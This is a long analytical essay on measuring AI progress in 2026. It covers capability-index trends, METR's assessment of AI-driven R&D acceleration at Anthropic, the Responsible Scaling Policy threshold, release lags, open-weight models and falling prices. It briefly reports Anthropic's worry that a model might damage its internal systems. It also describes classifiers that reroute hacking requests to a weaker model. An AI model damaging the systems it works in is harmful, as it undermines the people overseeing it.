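Some of the rise came from changes to the software around the model. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, says an earlier OpenAI model's score rose from about 7.8% to 38% when the software let it keep its previous reasoning. The matching score suggests this was GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, the software change accounts for about a third of the rise, and the other 62 points are still a very large gain for eight weeks.

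The older tests in the series show almost none of this. Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and Sol scored 92.5%, a small gap because there was little room left to improve. Astra was also unremarkable on the ECI, where MindStudio places it at the leading edge of the historical trend.

As on ARC-AGI-3, Astra was far ahead on tasks that a model must answer without writing out any working. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon on such tasks at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected these horizons to reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade, so Astra seems to have reached this level about three years early. The estimate is rough because the tasks were nearly too easy for Astra.

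Astra thus jumped ahead in some skills but stayed roughly on trend in general capability. The jump matters more than the trend to someone who needs an agent to handle unfamiliar software.

### What a single score hides

The ECI predicts most benchmark scores well, but some companies' models deviate from its predictions in consistent ways. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field, and that developers can inflate the index by training their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

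The index also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much in Ho and colleagues' method, even though no models had changed. People also tend to design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. The trend in the index therefore partly reflects which tests people choose to build, and the formula can correct for this only if its assumptions about difficulty and slope are right.

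A model's composite score can change after release. Artificial Analysis lists Astra at 57 on its index, but OpenAI's launch table gave 61.2, apparently from a different version of the index. We should only compare scores from the same version.

### Could progress be about to flatten?

A technology can grow rapidly even when it is about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), using METR's horizons for 15 leading models. They first fitted a single S-curve and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The curve fit the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did, but the comparison was unfair, as they acknowledge, because they fitted the horizons directly, which gave the longest ones the most weight, while METR fitted their logarithms.

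Later data contradict the single S-curve. A logistic curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so this one, which is steepest in mid-2025, implies a ceiling of about twice the level at that time. METR's current figures for that period range from 2 hours for o3 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5, so the ceiling would be roughly 4 to 7 hours. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and even the low end of its interval, 8.5 hours, is above that ceiling.

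Their main proposal is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's time horizon as the product of two S-curves:

time horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + boost from reasoning)

Base ability comes from larger models and better data, and the reasoning boost comes from training models to work through problems. Taking the logarithm of their product gives a sum, so the total can look like a steady exponential for years while one part speeds up and the other slows down. Ge and colleagues estimate that base ability passed its steepest point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless another breakthrough arrived.

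This is a plausible account of how technologies develop, but the statistical support is weak. Ge and colleagues judged the curve on the same data they fitted it to, and it has more adjustable numbers than an exponential. They present it as an alternative worth considering, not a firm forecast. Epoch AI's study doesn't refute it, since none of its eight curves levels off.

### What the 2026 results can separate

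The forecast of Ge and colleagues stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, so only later results can distinguish the two. At first, progress seemed to be flattening. Claude Fable 5 set a new high of 162.5 on the ECI on 9 June, and no later model in Epoch AI's data of 1 September beat it. By then the frontier was almost three points below the trend line, though still inside the 90% range. But GPT-6 Astra came out two days later at the leading edge of the trend, and METR's November update described some abilities as still improving exponentially, so progress had not levelled off by then.

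| Reading | What it predicts | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential since before 2024 | One straight line on the ECI | Predicted new scores less well than separate lines, except on WeirdML |
| One-off lift from reasoning training | A step up in late 2024, then about 6 points a year again | By June 2026 the frontier was about ten points higher than this |
| Lift and a new steady pace | About 14 points a year | Fits the ECI so far |
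| S-curves multiplied together | Levelling off from mid-2026 without a new breakthrough | No new ECI high for twelve weeks, then Astra |
| Continuing acceleration | Gains that keep getting larger each year | No sign on the ECI up to June 2026, but some on Anthropic's index |

We can check the last row with Epoch AI's scores. The frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If an acceleration had been well under way, the second period should have been faster. This is a crude check with only three models, but it suggests that growth in the ECI sped up once, around the arrival of reasoning models, and then stayed steady.

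A recent change in the pace of progress could still be too small to see. Epoch AI's trend line reaches about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 165 to 175 for the next record-setting model. A typical frontier model would take about five months to rise above that range if progress had doubled in speed, and the best score would take about three months to fall below it if progress had stopped.

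## Records from inside AI companies

Outside testers can only score the models they can access, and AI companies often have better unreleased ones. Benchmark scores also don't show why progress sped up. Companies have records that would help with both problems, including scores for unreleased models, computing budgets and logs of how staff use AI. They publish little of this, and they choose which parts.

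Outsiders have examined such records at length once. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated how much AI was speeding up research and development (R&D) at the company.

### What METR saw

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and what might stop it.

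In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists what Anthropic gave a group studying the company. The group saw benchmark scores for internal models, past gains in the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, counts of merged code, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

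METR took no payment for the work. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund METR, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR still depended heavily on Anthropic. It worked most closely with two employees whom it considered the company's leading experts on measuring this acceleration, and they collected data and did some of the analysis. Their help probably made the results more accurate but somewhat less independent.

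The bigger problem for readers is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR could only disclose that material had been removed and describe roughly what it was. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

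That is a reasonable concern, but it means the public can check only part of the case. METR acknowledges that people have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even people who saw everything did not fully agree, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### About twice as fast

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

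METR's overall judgement also takes the hidden evidence into account. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a clear right answer, and METR is less sure about messier work.

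| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of method and data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Allowing for Mythos's unusually large training run (Toby Ord) | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

The third row is lower partly because Anthropic's scores had been rising more slowly than the rest of the industry's. Suppose a company goes from gaining 10 points a year to gaining 19, while the rest of the industry gains 13.5 points a year throughout. The company's new pace is 1.9 times its old one but only 1.4 times the industry's. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'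 models. 80,000 Hours describes the first explanation as Anthropic catching up, in which case part of the speed-up would end once it did.

This also helps reconcile METR's finding with the public ECI, on which the frontier rose at the same pace before and after August 2025. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier follows the best released model from any company, so one company can speed up a lot while the line stays straight. Epoch AI's scores also leave out the models that Anthropic had not released.

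### A step or a steeper line?

Anthropic's released models seemed to show a single jump in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was well above the company's earlier trend and Claude Opus 4.7 was then back near that trend. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and no other change of pace.

A one-off jump in capabilities and a lasting speed-up look much the same at first. The next table shows how far above the old trend Anthropic's best model would be in each case. The middle column assumes a one-off gain of 5.8 points, as with Mythos Preview, and the last column assumes that progress sped up in October 2025 to 1.9 times the old pace of 13.6 points a year.

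| Date | Points above the old trend after one step | Points above the old trend on a steeper line |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 0 | 4.1 |
| April 2026 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| July 2026 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

In April, the two explanations differ by only 0.3 points, so Mythos Preview's score is not enough to choose between them. Claude Opus 4.6's result in February was close to the old line, which favoured a step. The best evidence comes from the summer and autumn, when the gap should stay the same if there was a step and keep growing if there wasn't.

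Anthropic had three newer, unreleased models in that period, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, and the last finished in September or October. All three were better than anything the public had seen. Once METR added them, a single step no longer fitted the scores. According to Zvi, the estimated speed-up rose to about 1.9 times, from the roughly 1.7 times Anthropic had given in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for a Haiku model.

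Toby Ord still thinks the step explains much of the rise. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that allowing for this leaves a speed-up of about 1.4 times. This is a good objection to the benchmark evidence, because a few models at the end of a trend line can change its slope a lot. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic had left in. METR has said the hidden evidence made it take the finding more seriously.

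Some outsiders have tried to check the result with public data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced. This is mildly reassuring, but public data can't replace the evidence that Anthropic removed. The case for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly strong, but the case for a full doubling depends largely on trusting METR.

### Was AI the cause?

METR is confident that computing power does not explain the change. Anthropic used more of it, but the amount it used for training was not growing faster than before. If training computation had tripled every year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would have added about the same number of points each year.

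METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help.

Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and what remains is partly a process of elimination. 80,000 Hours explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. Staff also described how AI had changed their research. One said that people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked, and that this had led to some very promising directions.

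The timing also seems to fit, since progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours at a time. But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 too. This weakens the argument from timing, because some of those causes would have sped up progress at the same date. METR mainly claims that AI's contribution grew during 2026 and now accounts for most of the speed-up.

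Most of this contribution is still assistance. People choose the research questions and direct the work, while Claude writes code and runs experiments. McCandlish agreed with METR that AI cannot yet on its own make the most important contributions to training a model, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might end the acceleration, such as a shortage of data, computing power for experiments, or ideas for better algorithms. It saw no evidence of a significant one within the next 12 months, so the feedback loop described earlier could continue for a while. But METR was not confident that no such bottleneck would appear, because its view of several possible ones had changed more than once as new information came in.

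METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction.

| The speed-up could be larger | The speed-up could be smaller |
|---|---|
| Some growth rates have risen further in recent months | Causes other than AI may deserve more weight |
| Anthropic is handing more research tasks to AI | Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers |
| Gains on the index have sometimes understated real-world effects | Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow |

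An index can understate real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, benchmark scores are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

### Merged code

Companies also have simpler records of AI-assisted work, and code is the easiest to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level. Claude writes most of this code, and the engineers direct and review it.

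Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. AI makes code easier to produce, so engineers will use it for things that were not worth writing before, such as small internal tools or extra tests. This additional code is probably much less valuable than the code they would have written anyway. An agent may also write 300 lines where a good engineer would have written 100.

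Even eight times as much useful code would not make research eight times as fast. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and the other half planning, reading results and waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast and changes nothing else, a job that took 100 hours now takes

50 / 8 + 50 = 56 hours

so the team works about 1.8 times as fast. If AI made the coding instant, the job would still take 50 hours. Very large increases in code are therefore compatible with a doubling of progress, but also with much smaller speed-ups if less of the work is coding.

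### What staff report

Anthropic's employees report much higher figures than METR. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In the spring, employees had reported about a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview.

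It isn't obvious what such a number means. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses a strict definition, under which a fourfold speed-up would mean that AI is as useful to the company as having all its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful in April. By the same standard, a twelvefold speed-up would be as useful as having staff do a year's work in a month.

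People answering a quick poll may instead be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. They may also count work they would never have done by hand. If Claude produces a report that would have taken an employee two weeks, the employee may count two weeks saved, even though the report was worth only an afternoon of work.

METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Past research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

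METR (2026) ran into the same difficulty when it surveyed people about how AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects that they remembered earlier findings of a gap between how much people think AI helps and how much it does. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

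Even if effective labour really did increase twelvefold, progress might only double. A twelvefold increase is about 3.6 doublings, so each doubling of effective labour would have to raise progress by about 21%. This is possible if research depends mainly on computing power for experiments, which faster staff cannot create. METR treats the polls and interviews as consistent with a doubled pace, but they would be about as consistent with a pace 1.5 or 3 times the original.

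### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic also estimates the share of its research that Claude does from start to finish under human supervision. The estimate rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This measure is more useful here than the amount of code because it is meant to distinguish handing over a whole piece of work from getting help with it.

However, the estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge how much a person contributed. It also says little about speed. If Claude takes over a quarter of the work and the same staff spend all their time on the rest, output rises by a third:

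1 / (1 − 0.25) = 1.33

The gain would be smaller if people spent much of the time saved on supervision, or if Claude led mostly routine projects. It could be larger if Claude also sped up the work that people still led. The rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is more informative than the level itself, since a steady bias in the ratings would affect both months.

OpenAI's records suggest that use of agents in research is growing just as quickly there. The company reports that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, or doubled about every 27 days. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it can't keep growing at this pace for long. The figure also measures how much computing power OpenAI uses on agents, not how much it gets from them. Researchers could run ten times as many agents and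 learn only slightly more if most runs repeat each other or test poor ideas.

Google has published less. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". No outside group has spent weeks with OpenAI's or Google's data as METR did with Anthropic's, so we don't know whether progress at those two companies has sped up by a similar amount.

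### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 matters more than usual because Anthropic has made promises that depend on it. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a capability threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to be closely monitoring the AI work inside the company and to have made its models much harder to steal.

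In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's (2026) account of the company's risk report. Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating.

The private version of the report was less clear-cut. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it still considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR seems right, because the uncertainty of several tenths in either direction was too large to distinguish 1.97 from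 2.03.

METR published its judgement of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), alongside the main investigation. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher commenting on her colleagues' work, thought the company seemed to have already crossed it, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy.

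McCandlish, who is responsible for the policy at Anthropic, neither confirmed nor rejected this that day. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would report on the speed of progress, including where the company stood against its policy.

Anthropic's position changed sooner than that, in documents for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change in wording. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, filed on 10 November, it said that it had now met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models.

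A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. It is still odd that Anthropic has accepted that the threshold applies without identifying a model that reached it.

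Part of the dispute is over whether the threshold covers all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. METR's best estimate for all acceleration is about two times, which is right at the threshold. For the part that AI causes, the 80% estimate gives a speed-up of about 1.8 times, just below it. Both figures are much too uncertain to settle the dispute, so Anthropic's decision to treat the threshold as met is sensible. Waiting for a clear measurement could mean acting long after the pace had doubled.

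At first, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications of its decision. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described some changes in an essay. He wrote that current AI could not yet build its successor without human involvement, but might be able to soon. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

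Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models one to two months apart. A 14-day wait would take up roughly a quarter to a half of that interval. A 90-day wait would outlast it, so people would often have trained the next model before they were allowed to use the previous one to help.

Anthropic has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. If its scores rise more slowly in early 2027, the delay could be the reason, so the slowdown would not show that AI had stopped speeding up research.

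## Release dates and prices: when a new ability becomes available

Anthropic's Model 2 finished training in July 2026, but customers still could not use it when METR published its assessment on 5 November. Delays like this determine who gets a new ability first. Price matters too, because far fewer people can use an ability that costs $300 a task than one that costs 30 cents.

### From Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

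Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates of these cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early signs during training pointed to very strong general abilities. Anthropic worried that the model might damage internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, and the limited release to cybersecurity partners followed 42 days later, on 7 April.

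The general release came 63 days after that, on 9 June, when Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5 the same day and advertised it as bringing "Mythos-level capabilities" to all customers (AWS, 2026). The release came 105 days after Anthropic's staff first used a model of this class.

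Some abilities took longer to become public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release describes classifiers, programs that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When the cybersecurity classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks. The hacking ability that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview was therefore still not public on 9 June. Another classifier flags work on building frontier models, because Anthropic did not want to speed up other developers.

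OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages, giving it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promising it to paying subscribers over the following days. At launch Astra refused advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, though OpenAI planned to relax this restriction for defenders within weeks. The launch date of a recent model is therefore a good guide to when people could use it for ordinary work, but not to when they could use its most dangerous abilities.

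A restricted ability can still affect the outside world. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find such flaws since before the public release, though other models may have found some of the flaws disclosed in June.

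### How long other models took

| Model | Earliest dated sign of it | General access | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished training in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days |
| o1 | OpenAI published scores on 12 September 2024 | 5 December 2024 | At least 84 days |
| o3 | OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days |
| Mythos class | Staff used it from 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | At least 105 days |
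| Anthropic's Model 2 | Finished training in July 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 97 days |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | Finished training in August or September 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 36 days |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Finished training in September or October 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 5 days |

These figures don't show whether lags are getting shorter, because they start at different points. OpenAI's documentation says when GPT-4's training ended, but the company has given no such date for o1 or o3, which it must have had before it announced them. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which many people regard as a forerunner of o1. Counting from that report would make o1's lag more than a year.

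The end points are uncertain too. GPT-4 was at first available mainly to paying subscribers, though Microsoft had already been running it in Bing for five weeks without naming it. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed slightly from the version it had demonstrated in December. For the last three models, the count stops at the date of METR's report. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days later, but it is unclear from the codenames whether it is one of the three. Some models are never released, including a 2022 Anthropic model that METR identified, according to The Indian Express.

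### What lengthens and shortens the wait

Safety testing alone can take very little time. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for a day before using it internally. Building safeguards takes longer, and Anthropic planned to use its experience with Mythos Preview to design them for later models. Anthropic chose to withhold the model largely because of its hacking ability, although the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. Another company with the same test results could have chosen differently.

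Shortages of computing power probably add to the delay. Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Serving a larger model to the same number of users takes more chips, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. The terms for Fable 5 also fit a shortage, since *Behold Mythos!* lists it as part of paid subscriptions but with possible extra charges after the first two weeks. Anthropic has not said how many days, if any, a lack of chips added to the delay.

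A company may also keep a model private to give its own researchers a better tool than their rivals have, and to stop competitors from training their own models on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. Leading companies commonly have such private models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which METR ran for a risk report published in spring 2026.

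Anthropic could delay its own model, but because of competition it had much less control over when the public got one as good. On 23 April, 16 days after the limited launch of Mythos Preview, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 Pro on general sale. It scored 161.3 on the ECI, about the same as the outside estimate for Mythos Preview. Customers could therefore buy roughly the same general ability 58 days after Anthropic's staff first had it, and 47 days before Fable 5 came out.

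### How long leads last

Epoch AI measures a record-setting model's lead by counting the days from its release until another model gets a higher ECI score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. The next-longest leads were 98 days for o1 and 96 days for o1-mini. Seventeen models held the lead between GPT-4's release and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

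Some of these changes at the top mean little. Any higher score ends a lead, even if the difference is well within the margin of error, and Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds benchmarks. In the data for this analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, but by September Fable 5 was on top.

Companies also overtake their own models. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's o3-pro took the lead on 10 June 2025, GPT-5 replaced it in August and GPT-5 Pro followed in October. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed them all on 18 November. OpenAI had led for 161 days, although none of its three models led for more than 61. Companies now release models so often that a single model can hardly lead for a year, even if its developer does.

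When leads are short, a company that slows down alone can quickly fall behind. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work would have time to catch up (quoted in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed.

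Companies could slow their releases while still improving their models in private, which would lengthen the release lag and leave outsiders knowing less about what the companies had. Anthropic's response includes a commitment to have outside evaluators work inside the company, where they could check for this. McCandlish mentions the commitment in a statement published by ETV Bharat. Critics called Anthropic's position contradictory after METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They have a point, but a company can ask for a joint slowdown and refuse to stop alone without contradicting itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in November.

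### Open-weight models and home computers

Open-weight models are models whose parameters the developer publishes, so anyone with suitable computers can run them, change them and remove their safeguards. Most of the best ones now come from Chinese companies. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best open models with the best closed models on the ECI. Since January 2026, the open models had been four months behind on average, with a gap of eight points. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

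We can calculate a lag from Epoch AI's scores. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 16 June 2026 and scored 152.7. The first closed model to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.4. The lag is 210 days, or about seven months. An eight-point gap also takes more than six months to close at the frontier's usual pace of 14 or 15 points a year. Four months therefore looks like a low estimate, though the interval around GLM-5.2's score, 149 to 160, is wide enough to be consistent with either four or seven months.

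Models that run on a single home computer are further behind. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. It compared models on two sets of exam-style questions, the Artificial Analysis index, and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The lag for agents could well be longer, since an agent on a long job needs a lot of memory to store the record of its work.

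These lags limit how long a company can keep a dangerous ability from the public. Anthropic can block hacking requests to Fable 5, but nobody can block them on an open-weight model of equal skill once people have downloaded it. If open models take four to seven months to catch up in hacking, as they seem to in general ability, defenders have about that long to fix their software. Both lags are measured against released models only, so open models are further behind the ones that companies keep to themselves.

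### The price of a given score

Companies charge for AI by the token, but models need very different numbers of tokens to answer the same question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) therefore measures the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score at each date. The example below illustrates the method with three invented models and a score of 75%.

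| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Cost per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 20,000 | 20 cents | 80% |
| B | $2 | 50,000 | 10 cents | 76% |
| C | $1 | 5,000 | 0.5 cents | 60% |

Model C doesn't reach 75%, so the price of that score is model B's 10 cents per question. If a new model then reaches 75% with 5,000 tokens per question at $4 per million tokens, the price drops to 2 cents, even though the new model's tokens cost twice as much as B's.

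Roodman and Bye used five benchmarks of mathematics, science, chess and other games, and found that the price of a given score falls by 47% a quarter on average. At that rate, about 8% of the original price is left after a year, roughly a 13-fold fall. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They estimate that o3 reached 75% for 30 cents a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna did so less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall in price. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that the score is adjusted for guessing, so 75% means answering 81.25% of the questions correctly. The starting date may be wrong, because Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, but in Epoch AI's own table that is the release date of o3-mini, and o3 came out in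 April.

A 725-fold fall in 18 months is about 80-fold a year, far faster than the average. This is partly because prices fall fastest at first, by 66% a quarter when a model has just reached a given score and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until rivals catch up. This explanation would fit the short leads on the ECI, but they did not test it.

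Other methods give quite different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates that range from 3-fold on one mathematics contest to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Prices are certainly falling, but 13-fold is only a rough average. That figure also assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest adequate model, which few do, and companies may have trained cheap models specifically for these tests.

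Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. They probably are, but subsidies can't explain most of the fall. If subsidies alone had caused a 13-fold fall, a company that used to break even would now be selling at a thirteenth of its costs.

### Why an agent's work can stay expensive

People who always want the best model have saved much less. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, its standard version cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 and $50. The output price fell by only a sixth in three and a half years, and a reasoning model writes many more tokens per question than GPT-4 did. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks had risen. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports that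 subscribers feel their credits run out sooner with each new model. People who can wait for a cheaper model to catch up save more. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, which costs $4 and $20, matches Fable 5.1 on many tasks.

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because they keep rereading their own work. If each step adds k tokens to the record and the model reads the whole record at every step, a job of n steps needs about

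input tokens = k × n² / 2

With 500 tokens per step, a 200-step job needs 10 million input tokens, which would cost $100 at Astra's price. Doubling the job to 400 steps quadruples the input to 40 million tokens and the bill to $400. Developers can reduce this a lot by summarising the record, or by storing text that the model has already processed, for which OpenAI charges a separate rate. Agents needed at least 30 million tokens for AISI's simulated attack, and 30 million tokens would cost about $300 at Astra's input price before any discount.

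Someone also has to check the result. Suppose an agent uses $10 worth of tokens on a report and an employee then spends half an hour reviewing it, at a cost of $30. If the tokens become 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $40 to about $31, a saving of 23%. Cheaper tokens cut the total by a much larger share when a computer can do the checking.

Higher spending does not fully explain agents' longer time horizons, though. Redwood Research counted an agent's success only if the run cost less than a chosen fraction of what a human would charge for the same task. Horizons doubled about every three months even under the strictest limit. The result could be too favourable, because agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. But it suggests that the cost of running an agent grows roughly in proportion to the human work it replaces.

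Total spending can therefore rise quickly while prices fall. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

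## Usage logs and surveys: how many people and firms use AI and agents

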